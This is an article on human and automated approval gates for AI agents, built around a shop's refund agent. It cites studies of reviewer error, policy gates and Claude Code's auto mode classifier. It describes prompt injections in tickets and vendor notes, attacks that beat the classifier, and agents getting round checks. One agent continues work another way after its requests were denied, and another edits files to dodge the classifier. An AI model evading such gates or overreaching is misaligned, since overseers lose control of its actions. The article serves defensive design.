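Computer-use tools operate a screen with mouse and keyboard. In the JavaScript SDK, one pending approval for such a tool can cover a batch of actions, such as moving the pointer and then clicking. OpenAI tells developers to read the full list of actions when they build an approval interface. If the interface displayed only the first action in this example, a reviewer could approve the click without seeing it.

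Arguments can also refer to something that changes after approval. If a reviewer approves running a script by its file name, the agent might rewrite the file before the script runs. The application can show the reviewer the file's contents, store a hash (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the contents do), and check the file against that hash just before running it. A similar check makes sense when an application uses Microsoft Agent Framework without a saved session. In Microsoft's example, the caller sends the approval request back along with the decision, so a service that lets a browser hold the request should compare the returned request with its own copy.

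Some approval systems let the reviewer edit a call before approving it. Wang and colleagues give LangChain as an example. The harness then has to apply its rules again to the edited values before running the call with them, because a reviewer can also make mistakes, such as mistyping an amount.

Finally, one approval should lead to one refund. If a developer sets a time limit on a function tool, the SDK by default reports a timeout to the model so that the model can recover. But the payment may have gone through just after the limit. If the model tries again, the reviewer sees what looks like an ordinary $60 request, and approving it could refund the kettle twice. The payment code should therefore check the order for earlier refunds every time it runs.

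### Calls that never reach the reviewer

Even a carefully designed approval prompt can't stop actions that don't go through it. The clearest case is the hosted shell, which doesn't support the SDK's approval options. OpenAI lets developers turn off the shell's network access or restrict it to listed addresses, but commands still run without a pause. A partial remedy is to give the hosted shell to a separate agent and require approval for calling that agent, so a person approves the job as a whole but not the individual commands.

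The same documentation describes an experimental tool that hands coding tasks to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The sample configuration turns on network access and sets `approval_policy="never"`. A developer who copies it cannot rely on the outer application's approval prompts to cover what Codex does during the task.

A refund tool inside a specialist sub-agent also needs its own approval setting. When the main agent uses the specialist through `Agent.as_tool()`, any approval the specialist needs appears in the main agent's run, and the application resumes the main agent from there.

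OpenAI also shows a function tool that starts another agent directly with `Runner.run` and returns only its final answer, without checking the inner run's `interruptions`. If that agent called a refund tool marked as requiring approval, the refund would not run, but nobody would receive the approval request. The developer might be tempted to remove the approval requirement to get the refund working, but the correct fix is to handle the inner interruptions or use `as_tool()`.

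OpenAI's JavaScript SDK runs input guardrails in parallel with the agent by default, so the agent may already have sent an email when a guardrail triggers. A refund that needs approval would still be waiting for it. Setting `runInParallel` to `false`, or `run_in_parallel=False` in Python, makes the guardrail finish before the model starts. The shop's tools have effects outside the program, so this blocking mode is worth the delay.

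An input guardrail doesn't check the tickets even when it is blocking, because it examines the initial input to the first agent, and the shop's agent fetches the ticket text later through a tool. A tool guardrail is better for checking refunds because it can run before every call to the function it is attached to. In the JavaScript SDK, though, tool guardrails don't apply to hosted tools or to the built-in computer, shell and patch tools.

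The approval condition may also be too narrow. In one example from OpenAI, an email needs approval only if its subject contains the word "refund". An email with the subject "Your money is on its way" would go out unreviewed even if its body promised a refund, and so would an email with no subject. The model writes the subject, so hostile text in a ticket can influence whether a person reviews the email.

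A longer word list would always miss some wordings. Checking the recipient against the shop's records is a better condition, although a harmful message to the right customer would still pass.

### Saving a paused run

A reviewer may take hours to answer, so the application can serialize the run state, turning it into text that a database can store. When the decision arrives, the application loads the text and resumes the run. The server does not have to stay on in the meantime.

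Besides the pending refund, the saved text includes the application's context, the approvals, the tool input and information about nested agents, according to OpenAI. If the developer has put the shop's payment key in the context, the key ends up in the database, its backups and any queue that carries the state. The payment code should instead fetch the key from a secret store when it runs. Replacing the context when the state is loaded doesn't remove a secret from copies that already exist. The JavaScript SDK omits keys for its tracing service by default, but not secrets the developer has put in the context.

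Someone who can edit the saved state could alter a pending refund or record an approval that nobody gave, so the shop should keep the state where the agent's Python tool can't write. The shop can also store a hash of the approved call separately to detect tampering.

A version marker guards against a more ordinary problem, which is that the code may change while the run is paused. Suppose a reviewer approves the kettle refund on Friday, when `issue_refund` pays the original card. Over the weekend, a developer changes the tool to pay the customer's most recently saved card. On Monday the resumed run has the same order number and amount, but the money goes to a card the reviewer never approved. If the saved state records the version of the shop's code, the application can run the old version or ask for approval again.

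The SDK also changes. NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.9.1* lists a new format for saved state, with explicit rules for reading older formats. That release came out twelve days after the approval flow. OpenAI's *Release process/changelog* allows changes that break existing code whenever the middle version number goes up, although many such releases contain none. For long waits, OpenAI suggests installing two versions of the JavaScript SDK side by side and using the marker to choose between them. It also requires every agent in a saved run to have a unique name, because the SDK uses the names to find the right agent when the run resumes.

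## What human reviewers catch and what they approve by mistake

An approval gate stops a bad call only if the reviewer rejects it. The main measure of reviewer performance is the unsafe approval rate, the share of policy-violating requests that reviewers approve. This rate means little without the legitimate approval rate, because a reviewer who rejects everything has an unsafe approval rate of zero.

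### Forbidden results from permitted steps

A reviewer can recognize some violations from the call alone, such as a refund to a stranger's card. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls these local violations. In a cumulative violation, steps that each look permitted add up to a forbidden result.

In one example, an agent is reconciling supplier invoices for a user who wants the outside auditor to receive only the totals. Hostile instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user's policy allows the tool and the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The request is forbidden only because the file contains the raw rows, which the agent put there several steps earlier.

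The support agent can run into the same problem with refunds. If the shop's $200 limit applies to each order, a second $150 refund on the same order exceeds it, even though its arguments may be identical to the first refund's.

### Four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them violations, for 960 decisions in total.

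The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action, and the second screen added the exact arguments. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full chronological log of events. The fourth, the consequence summary, contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant events and showed their combined effect just above the buttons. In the invoice case, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer still had to judge whether that broke the user's instructions.

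| Screen | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
| Consequence summary | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

With the conventional prompt, reviewers approved more than half of the violations. Giving them more information accounted for 22.5 of the 31 points of improvement between the first screen and the last. Reviewers also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, but unsafe approvals fell about five times as far, so general caution doesn't explain the improvement.

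The advantage of the summary over the log is less certain. After adjustment for factors such as the type of task and the order of the requests, the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 points lower with the summary than with the log. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true difference under the statistical model, runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The summary may therefore be no better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals. Participants decided about five seconds faster with the summary, but found the two screens about equally demanding.

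The summary did not reduce mistaken approvals when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such violations with either screen. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

The participants were unpaid and recruited through social media, so they may have been less careful than an employee who handles refunds for a living, or more careful than a tired one. The researchers did not preregister their analysis, which would have meant publicly committing to it before collecting the data. The even split between violations and legitimate requests is the biggest obstacle to applying these rates to a real shop.

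### The monitor behind the summary

The user study assumed that every summary was correct. In practice, software has to work out the consequences, and Hossain and colleagues built a monitor to do this. It records the calls the agent actually makes and ignores the agent's own account of them. It also tracks lineage, meaning which data each file came from. If the agent writes a file *z′* from inputs *z₁* to *zₖ*, the monitor applies this rule:

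*L*(*z′*) ⊇ *L*(*z₁*) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*zₖ*)

Here *L*(*z*) is the set of sources behind *z*, so the new file's set includes the sources of everything used to make it. A file of invoice totals also comes from the raw rows, so the monitor has to check how the agent derived the file as well as where the data came from.

Before a consequential call, the monitor compares the expected effect with the user's policy. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if its records are incomplete, "unknown". The researchers also used it as a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns.

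In a test on 120 violating calls, the monitor detected 107 (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It wrongly flagged five of 120 legitimate calls. With the monitor as a gate, one agent carried out an unauthorized action in 6 of 120 malicious runs (5.0%), down from 52 (43.3%), and a second agent did so in 7, down from 58. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 benign runs.

The monitor detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations when it had a record of earlier steps, but only 16 without one. When some events were withheld from the record, it detected 51, and blocking the unknowns reduced benign completion to 76.7%. Attacks adapted to the monitor lowered detection to 60 of 80.

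These tests used 24 attack templates and two small language models, so they don't show how well the monitor would handle a more capable agent or a persistent attacker. The support agent's Python tool would also make it harder to keep a complete record, because one call can read and combine many files. The sandbox would have to report to the monitor which files the code read.

If the monitor misses a violation, the reviewer may receive a summary that makes a bad call look safe. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether reviewers notice deliberately wrong summaries, which their study did not do. They also suggest sending unknown cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing, instead of blocking them all.

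### Rules that hand the decision back

Another way to reduce the reviewer's work is to settle some decisions in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three designs with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They all supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, actions beyond what the user had requested, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

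The first group approved or denied each action themselves. In the second group, a language model let eight actions run and referred the other ten to the participant. The third group wrote rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

The rules blocked the fewest overreaching actions, 39.6%, compared with 59.6% for per-action approval and 53.9% for automatic review. After adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between the rules and automatic review was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

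Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", so they decided very little in advance. The 35 people in this group faced a total of 245 overreaching actions. Their "never" rules blocked 31, their "allow" rules let 15 run, and their "ask" rules prompted them about the other 199. They approved 133 of those prompts, which accounted for most of the 148 overreaching actions that ran.

That is an approval rate of 67%, compared with 40% in the group that decided every action. Some of the gap may come from selection, because participants who strongly objected to a type of action could choose "never" and avoid the prompt. But selection can't explain all of it, because even with the "never" rules counted, 60% of overreaching actions ran in the rules group, compared with 40% in the per-action group. Yan's data do not show why people approved more often after writing rules.

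Overreach is also a milder failure than a prompt injection, since a user may welcome an unrequested action. For example, nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, the approval rates are 61% and 32%, so the call doesn't account for the gap.

Human approval was also the weak point under automatic review. The model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. The test was small, so it is weak evidence of how often automatic reviewers make mistakes in general.

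"Never" would have been the best rule for private information, because every action involving it in the simulation was overreach. Yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask", which was reasonable because they didn't know which actions were coming. The shop, by contrast, already knows that a refund should never go to a different card, so it can forbid that outright. An "ask" rule makes sense only where the answer depends on the case.

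The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing the rules. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a team can't judge its approval process by asking reviewers whether they feel in control.

### How developers handle requests

Professional experience does not seem to solve the problem. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of these developers, 64% often did so for at least one type. The most common was access to the internet, outside services or connected tools, at 36%, and 21% often approved reading passwords and other sensitive files without close review.

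Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were not clearly more careful about its actions. Among them, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who reported none (43%). This association remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests.

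Approving a familiar, low-risk action without much thought can be sensible. The researchers also discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions, many because people had completed the survey too quickly. The habits are self-reported, but developers have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time.

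About three-quarters of respondents checked more carefully when the agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. An injected request that resembles the agent's normal work would not prompt this extra care.

Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access. The shop's reviewers would therefore probably let the agent read a hostile ticket even if the harness required their approval, so the protection has to come later, when the agent tries to issue a refund or send an email.

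Records of actual decisions also point to declining attention. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on the code fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. The agents may have improved, and the study could not rule this out because it had no direct measure of code quality. Approval of human-written changes to the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

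Confidence is a poor guide to whether a reviewer has caught a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily noticed faulty work when a check visibly failed, but they often missed silent defects and remained highly confident. An injected refund is more like a silent defect, because nothing fails before the reviewer has to decide.

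### A day of 200 approvals

Suppose the shop's agent makes 200 calls a day that need approval, and hostile tickets cause two of them. The estimates below use the rates and median times from Hossain and colleagues' study.

| Screen | Reviewer time | Injected calls approved | Legitimate calls refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 54 minutes | 1.1 | 16.5 |
| Exact arguments | 78 minutes | 0.9 | 19.8 |
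| Full log | 129 minutes | 0.7 | 24.8 |
| Consequence summary | 111 minutes | 0.5 | 28.1 |

Reviewing 200 calls with the conventional prompt takes about 54 minutes at the median of 16.3 seconds per call. The real total could be longer, since a median doesn't reflect a few very slow decisions. Reviewers approve an average of 1.1 of the two injected calls (55%) and refuse 8.3% of the 198 legitimate ones.

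With the consequence summary instead of the conventional prompt, the shop spends almost another hour a day on reviews, stops about 0.6 more injected calls, and refuses about 12 more legitimate ones. If the two decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of the two injected calls gets through is still 42% with the summary, compared with 80% with the conventional prompt.

The reviewer using the summary would refuse about 30 calls a day, of which only one or two are injected. In the study, the summary had the highest overall accuracy, but that result depended on half the requests being violations. With violations at 1%, the conventional prompt would lead to more correct decisions (91% against 86%) because people approve more when they use it. Accuracy is therefore the wrong target for the shop, since a leaked customer record does more harm than a delayed refund.

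The hard limit on refunds also affects whether the extra hour is worthwhile. If both injected calls are refunds capped at $200, the summary prevents at most about $120 of losses a day. The hour is easier to justify for emails, where one mistaken approval could release data that the shop can't get back. A heavier workload may also lead people to turn the prompts off. Users had done so in 80 of the 290 reports analyzed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026).

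The study's rates may not hold when attacks are this rare. People searching for something tend to miss it more often when it seldom appears. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. The shop's rate of injected calls, two in 200, is also 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect also appears in radiologists and airport screeners, and that training does not remove it.

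Searching an image is different from judging a refund, but some evidence also comes from judgment tasks. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labeling data also missed more targets as targets became rarer. In one experiment where 10% of items were targets, individuals missed more than half of them.

Pooling several people's judgments did not reduce the misses in that case. A majority vote among three reviewers using the conventional prompt would not reduce them either. If each reviewer independently approves 55% of violations, the majority would approve about 57%. Requiring two reviewers to approve a call before it runs would lower the rate to about 30%, but it would double the work and block more legitimate calls.

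Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one, which increases misses and usually reduces false alarms. People mostly remain able to recognize the targets. Several of the earlier experiments the paper reviews found this shift mainly when people received feedback on their answers. Without feedback, people sorting items one at a time sometimes did the opposite and applied the rare category more broadly.

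If the shop's reviewers refuse a refund, the customer will probably complain, but a wrongful refund may go unnoticed. That should push reviewers toward approving, so the table probably underestimates how many injected calls get through and overestimates how many legitimate ones reviewers refuse. No study cited here measures the size of either error for agent approvals.

### What an approval request should show

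The request should begin with the limit the shop has set, in its original wording, so that the reviewer doesn't have to remember it. Next should come the exact call, taken from the harness's records, and a statement of what will have happened once it runs, including any earlier steps that matter. A second refund for the cracked kettle might look like this:

```text
Shop's rule:   Refund no more than the customer paid, up to $200 per order
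Pending call:  issue_refund, order 4417, $60.00
Paid to:       Original card, ending 0923
Result:        $120 refunded on an order that cost $60
Evidence:      Order record; refund issued Tuesday; ticket text
Not checked:   Whether the customer returned the kettle
If wrong:      Shop must ask the customer to return the money
```

The "Result" line shows the cumulative violation. Without it, the reviewer would see only a $60 refund for a $60 kettle. The harness, not the model, should calculate this line. Each item of evidence should link to the original record, and any missing evidence should be marked as missing.

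Describing the effect matters even more for code. In 31 of the user reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. One prompt showed only `python3 setup.py`, a routine-looking command that runs whatever the script contains. A better request would list the files the script can change and the network addresses it can reach. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in a file, were less likely to approve several sensitive types of action without close review. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people look more carefully when they have something concrete to check.

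Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether an action can be undone and how. A "reversible" label alone could mislead, though, because people disagree about what it covers. In *Can You Undo It?* (2026), a reviewer working with AI suggestions rated the reversibility of 148 agent tools and matched the researchers' draft ratings for only 75. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who could carry out the recovery. The example above instead states who would have to do what.

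An approval request should also let the reviewer stop all further work on the ticket, as a separate option from rejecting the request. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues denied several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued the work another way.

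## Letting rules or a second model decide

Reviewers approve many bad calls even when the request is well presented, and reading 200 requests a day takes the shop an hour or two. Code can make some of these decisions instead, either by applying fixed rules to the values in a call or by using a second language model to check whether the call fits the task.

### Five checks on a refund

ScopeGate, which Mellafe Zuvic built after auditing framework defaults, sits between the model's tool call and the tool. It runs these checks in order and refuses the call at the first failure:

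1. The policy must list the tool.
2. Each restricted argument must have a value on that argument's allowlist.
3. A payment or refund amount must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. If the tool requires an idempotency key, the harness must supply one. This is an identifier that lets a payment service recognize a repeated request and carry it out only once.
5. The gate allows a call only if it has passed everything else, and treats any error as a refusal.

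Suppose a shop's harness opens a ticket about a cracked kettle and applies a policy that allows refunds only on order 4417, up to $200. The harness supplies an idempotency key each time.

| Call | Tool listed? | Order allowed? | Amount within ceiling? | Key present? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 on order 4417 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Runs |
| $60 on order 5120 | Yes | No | Not reached | Not reached | Refused |
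| $600 on order 4417 | Yes | Yes | No | Not reached | Refused |

ScopeGate checks only that a key exists. If the harness creates a new key whenever the model retries after a timeout, the payment service will treat the retry as a new refund. The key should therefore stay the same for every attempt at the same refund.

Mellafe Zuvic first tested the gate on 48 prepared variants of unauthorized calls, including altered names, wrong data types, odd amounts and missing keys. The final version allowed none of them. The same tests had exposed the prototype's "not a number" error.

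In a 40-round adaptive run that followed, another model received the gate's reasons for refusing and tried again. None of its 29 unauthorized attempts got through. Of the other 11 calls, nine were malformed and two were legitimate. In a separate test, the gate refused none of 10 legitimate calls.

These samples are small, especially the last, and the gate's author wrote the tests. But the same paper shows why a gate is needed. When an injection looked like a routine finance update, two inexpensive models attempted an unauthorized payout in all ten of their trials, and ScopeGate blocked every attempt. A support desk that handles many tickets has good reason to choose a cheap model, but in a wider test of 27 models, the cheaper ones attempted an unauthorized action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for flagship models.

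### Keeping the policy away from the model

An injection can change the order number in a call, so the model must not be able to change the list the gate checks that number against. Mellafe Zuvic also rules out policies that a model drafted in advance, that take values from earlier model output, or that the gate fetches over a connection the model can influence. For the shop, the list of allowed orders should come from the customer's logged-in account. If the harness copied order numbers from the ticket, a stranger could authorize a refund on any order by mentioning it there.

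Mellafe Zuvic also wants the policy to stay fixed for the whole conversation, but permissions can change partway through. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) points out that a refund may be allowed while a delegation is active and forbidden once someone revokes it. A gate with a fixed policy would keep allowing the refund. Short runs reduce this risk, and the harness can end a run when someone revokes a permission.

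### The same rule in Semantic Kernel

A function invocation filter can hold these checks. The version below uses the interface from Microsoft's 2024 redesign:

```csharp
public class ShopGate(TicketPolicy policy) : IFunctionInvocationFilter
{
    public async Task OnFunctionInvocationAsync(
        FunctionInvocationContext context,
        Func<FunctionInvocationContext, Task> next)
    {
        bool allowed = context.Function.Name switch
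        {
            "read_ticket" or "find_order" => true,
            "issue_refund" => RefundAllowed(context.Arguments),
            _ => false
        };

        if (!allowed)
        {
            context.Result = new FunctionResult(context.Result, "Call refused.");
            return;
        }
        await next(context);
    }

    private bool RefundAllowed(KernelArguments args) =>
        policy.Orders.Contains($"{args["order_id"]}")
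        && int.TryParse($"{args["amount_cents"]}", out int cents)
        && cents > 0 && cents <= policy.CeilingCents
        && policy.IdempotencyKey is not null;
}
```

`TicketPolicy` stands for values the harness loads from the shop's records before the run starts. The filter blocks any function without an entry, so the email and Python tools won't work until the developer writes rules for them.

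If the shop uses several filters, the gate should be the last one to run before the function, because a later filter could change the amount the gate had checked.

### What the lists miss

A second $60 refund on order 4417 would pass all five of ScopeGate's checks, and so would a $200 refund for the $60 kettle. The gate checks each value separately, so the shop's payment code still has to compare the refund with the order and any earlier refunds.

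That comparison depends on the shop's records being right. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) gives the example of a payment that needs a low risk score. The limit is 0.60 if the score comes from a credit check and 0.52 if it comes from a sanctions screen. A gate reads a score of 0.46, labeled as a credit check, and approves the payment.

The payment should still pass if only the label is wrong, because 0.46 is below the stricter limit, or if only the score is out of date, because the correct score of 0.56 is below the looser limit. If both are wrong, the payment should have failed, because 0.56 is above the stricter limit. CAGE tests every combination of small errors like these and sends the decision to a person if any combination would make the payment unsafe. The shop's gate could have a simpler version of this problem if it read a cached order that didn't yet show Tuesday's refund.

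Precise rules are hardest to write for open-ended tasks. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) analyzes 22 runs in which its checks raised false alarms. In 15 of them, the user had authorized the recipient in ordinary prose, but the allowlist did not use that information. Ambiguous policies caused the other seven.

Strict rules can also block a lot of legitimate work. A formal authorization system described in *FAVA* (2026), which deliberately refuses unclear cases, allowed only 57.7% of harmless actions. A pattern-matching guard in the same comparison blocked every legitimate action on one benchmark. *Same Operation, Different Permission* warns that users frustrated by repeated refusals may turn the guard off or grant broader permissions.

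Someone also has to maintain the lists. The shop can generate its allowed orders automatically, but if the agent also emails couriers and suppliers, an employee has to add new addresses and remove old ones. A list that nobody updates will block new suppliers and still allow former ones.

### Rules written for each task

A support agent needs much the same limits on every ticket, but a general assistant needs different rules for every request, and people don't want to write those by hand. In Li, Cao and Xiao's *ToolFence* (2026), a separate model writes the rules before the agent reads any outside content.

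This model receives only the user's request and the operator's descriptions of the tools. For each tool the task needs, it writes an entry that limits how often the agent may use the tool and specifies where each sensitive argument must come from. The source can be the request itself, a trusted record, or a particular field in another tool's output. Ordinary code then checks every call against these entries.

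For example, a user might ask the agent to pay $100 to BillPay. If a planted instruction changes the recipient, the call fails. A second payment to BillPay also fails, because the request authorized only one. If the rules omit a legitimate step, an isolated model reviews the proposed call and can add a rule for those exact values.

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with four models on four attack benchmarks. With the model Qwen3-max, the share of attacks that succeeded changed as follows:

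| Benchmark | Kind of attack | No defense | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Instructions in tool outputs | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| ASB | Injected content and poisoned memory | 40.2% | 4.2% |
| MCPTox | Poisoned tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% |
| AgentLAB | Attacks spread over many steps | 76.3% | 29.4% |

On AgentDojo tasks without an attack, completion fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. The result was weakest on AgentLAB, where attackers planted text in several records to make a harmful action look like a necessary step. This sometimes led the reviewing model to grant overly broad permissions.

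A separate experiment with 285 unauthorized proposals tested how much detail the rules need. Rules that specified only the tool let through 89% of the proposals. Adding the source of each value, the stage of the task and a limit on uses reduced this to five proposals, or 1.75%. All five came from one task in which the user's request named the attacker's account and described it as a new landlord's.

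That failure matters for the shop because a customer's ticket looks like a user's request. If a developer passed the ticket to ToolFence as the trusted request, a hostile customer could help write the rules. The trusted request should instead be the shop's instruction to handle the ticket, with the order and amount limits taken from shop records.

ClawGuard, from Zhao and colleagues, also has a model derive rules from the request before the first tool call, but the user can review and edit them. The rules list permitted and forbidden commands, file paths and network addresses. No rule for an individual task can override the operator's own prohibitions. ClawGuard asks the user about any call that the lists don't settle and blocks it if no answer arrives in time.

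These rules suit the shop's Python tool better than its refund tool. They could stop a script from contacting an unknown server, but as described they don't check order numbers or amounts. ToolFence checks such values.

Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard with five models on six benchmarks. Without it, the models resisted at least 92.8% of attacks hidden in web pages and documents, and ClawGuard raised this to at least 99%. The gains were larger for attacks in tool descriptions and in skill files, which are reusable packages of instructions and scripts. The average share of attacks stopped rose from 56.7% to 86.7% on SkillInject, from 62.1% to 89.5% on MCPTox, and from 75.9% to 94.2% on MCPSecurityBench.

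On ordinary tasks, agents with ClawGuard kept 87.4% of their original completion rate when the researchers refused every request for approval, and 95.1% when they allowed up to three approvals per task. The researchers also refused every request in the security tests, so 87.4% is the figure to compare with the security results. A user who approves requests to get the higher completion rate might also approve an attack.

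Some attacks succeeded without the agent making a suspicious tool call. One skill file told the agent to skip its review of environmentally friendly websites and give them high scores. Neither system can do much when the agent makes a bad judgment but takes only permitted actions.

Both systems also break Mellafe Zuvic's rule that no model may write the policy. Writing the rules before the agent reads outside content removes the most obvious way to corrupt them, and ClawGuard's user confirmation adds another check. The model can still make an ordinary mistake, so a shop with simple limits has little reason to have a model write its rules.

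### A second model as the reviewer

Other calls have no field that a simple rule can usefully check. Whether a shell command or the body of an email is appropriate depends on the task, and a second model can consider the call and the task together. The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, which Anthropic introduced as a research preview in March (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan.

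According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads, edits inside the project and actions covered by a user's narrow allow rules run without review by the second model, called the classifier. The classifier examines other actions, such as shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans toward blocking. If the decision is to block, it considers the same information again with more reasoning.

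| Test set | Error measured | Quick decision only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the unnecessary blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure amounts to about nine actions, so it is imprecise. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to overwrite the project's history.

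The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence its decision, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach it directly. But the classifier also lacks context. If the agent cancels a particular job, the classifier can't determine whether the job number came from a search or the agent made it up.

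A shop that used this design for refunds would have a bigger problem, because the kettle's price and any earlier refunds also arrive as tool outputs. The harness would have to pass those facts from the shop's records to the reviewing model and leave out the ticket text.

### Testing auto mode

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of 128 prompts for software operations tasks. Each prompt makes the user's goal clear but leaves the exact target, the possible extent of the damage or the level of risk unclear. For instance, an agent told to remove old files might have to guess which ones count as old.

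*SteerBench-Work* (2026) reports that the test included 253 state-changing actions. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that auto mode allowed as many as 81% of the actions it should have blocked, and that 36.8% of actions, or about 93, fell outside the classifier's scope. Delattre and colleagues note that an agent could sometimes get the same result through actions the classifier didn't check. For example, Claude Code exempts edits to project files from the classifier's checks, so an agent could change a setting by editing a file even if the classifier would have blocked a command with the same effect.

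AmPermBench uses deliberately ambiguous tasks, so its 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. *SteerBench-Work* adds that blocking a safe action may be defensible when it is unclear what the user authorized, so the benchmark's false positives are hard to interpret too. An organization that gives its agents vague instructions will probably get results closer to AmPermBench's than to Anthropic's.

Anthropic published further tests in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

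This is strong evidence that people stop reading prompts, but it probably overstates auto mode's advantage. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would have done them little harm, and clearly dangerous commands are easier for a classifier to judge than AmPermBench's ambiguous ones. Yan's much smaller study of people without a software background found no benefit from automatic review.

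Apollo Research, an outside firm, also attacked auto mode with synthetic examples. Changes made in response lowered the miss rate from 12% to 7%. In another outside test, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This result is weak evidence of the classifier's effect, because attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with permission checks turned off. The same test provides better evidence from OpenAI's Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review, although the two modes may differ in other ways.

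A more determined attacker can do better. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes an attack, published by the security researcher Rehberger in August 2026, that succeeded against auto mode in 60% to 80% of a small number of runs. The article argues that developers should rely on operating-system isolation and control of outgoing network traffic as the security boundary. Anthropic likewise doesn't present auto mode as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

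### Rules first, then a model

Li and colleagues compared rules, a reviewing model and a combination of the two, using Llama 3.3 70B on the ASB benchmark:

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Model reviews per task | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 45.4% | 40.1% | 0 | 1.0× |
| Rules only | 4.8% | 35.8% | 0 | 1.5× |
| Model reviews every call | 7.0% | 42.0% | 2.8 | 3.6× |
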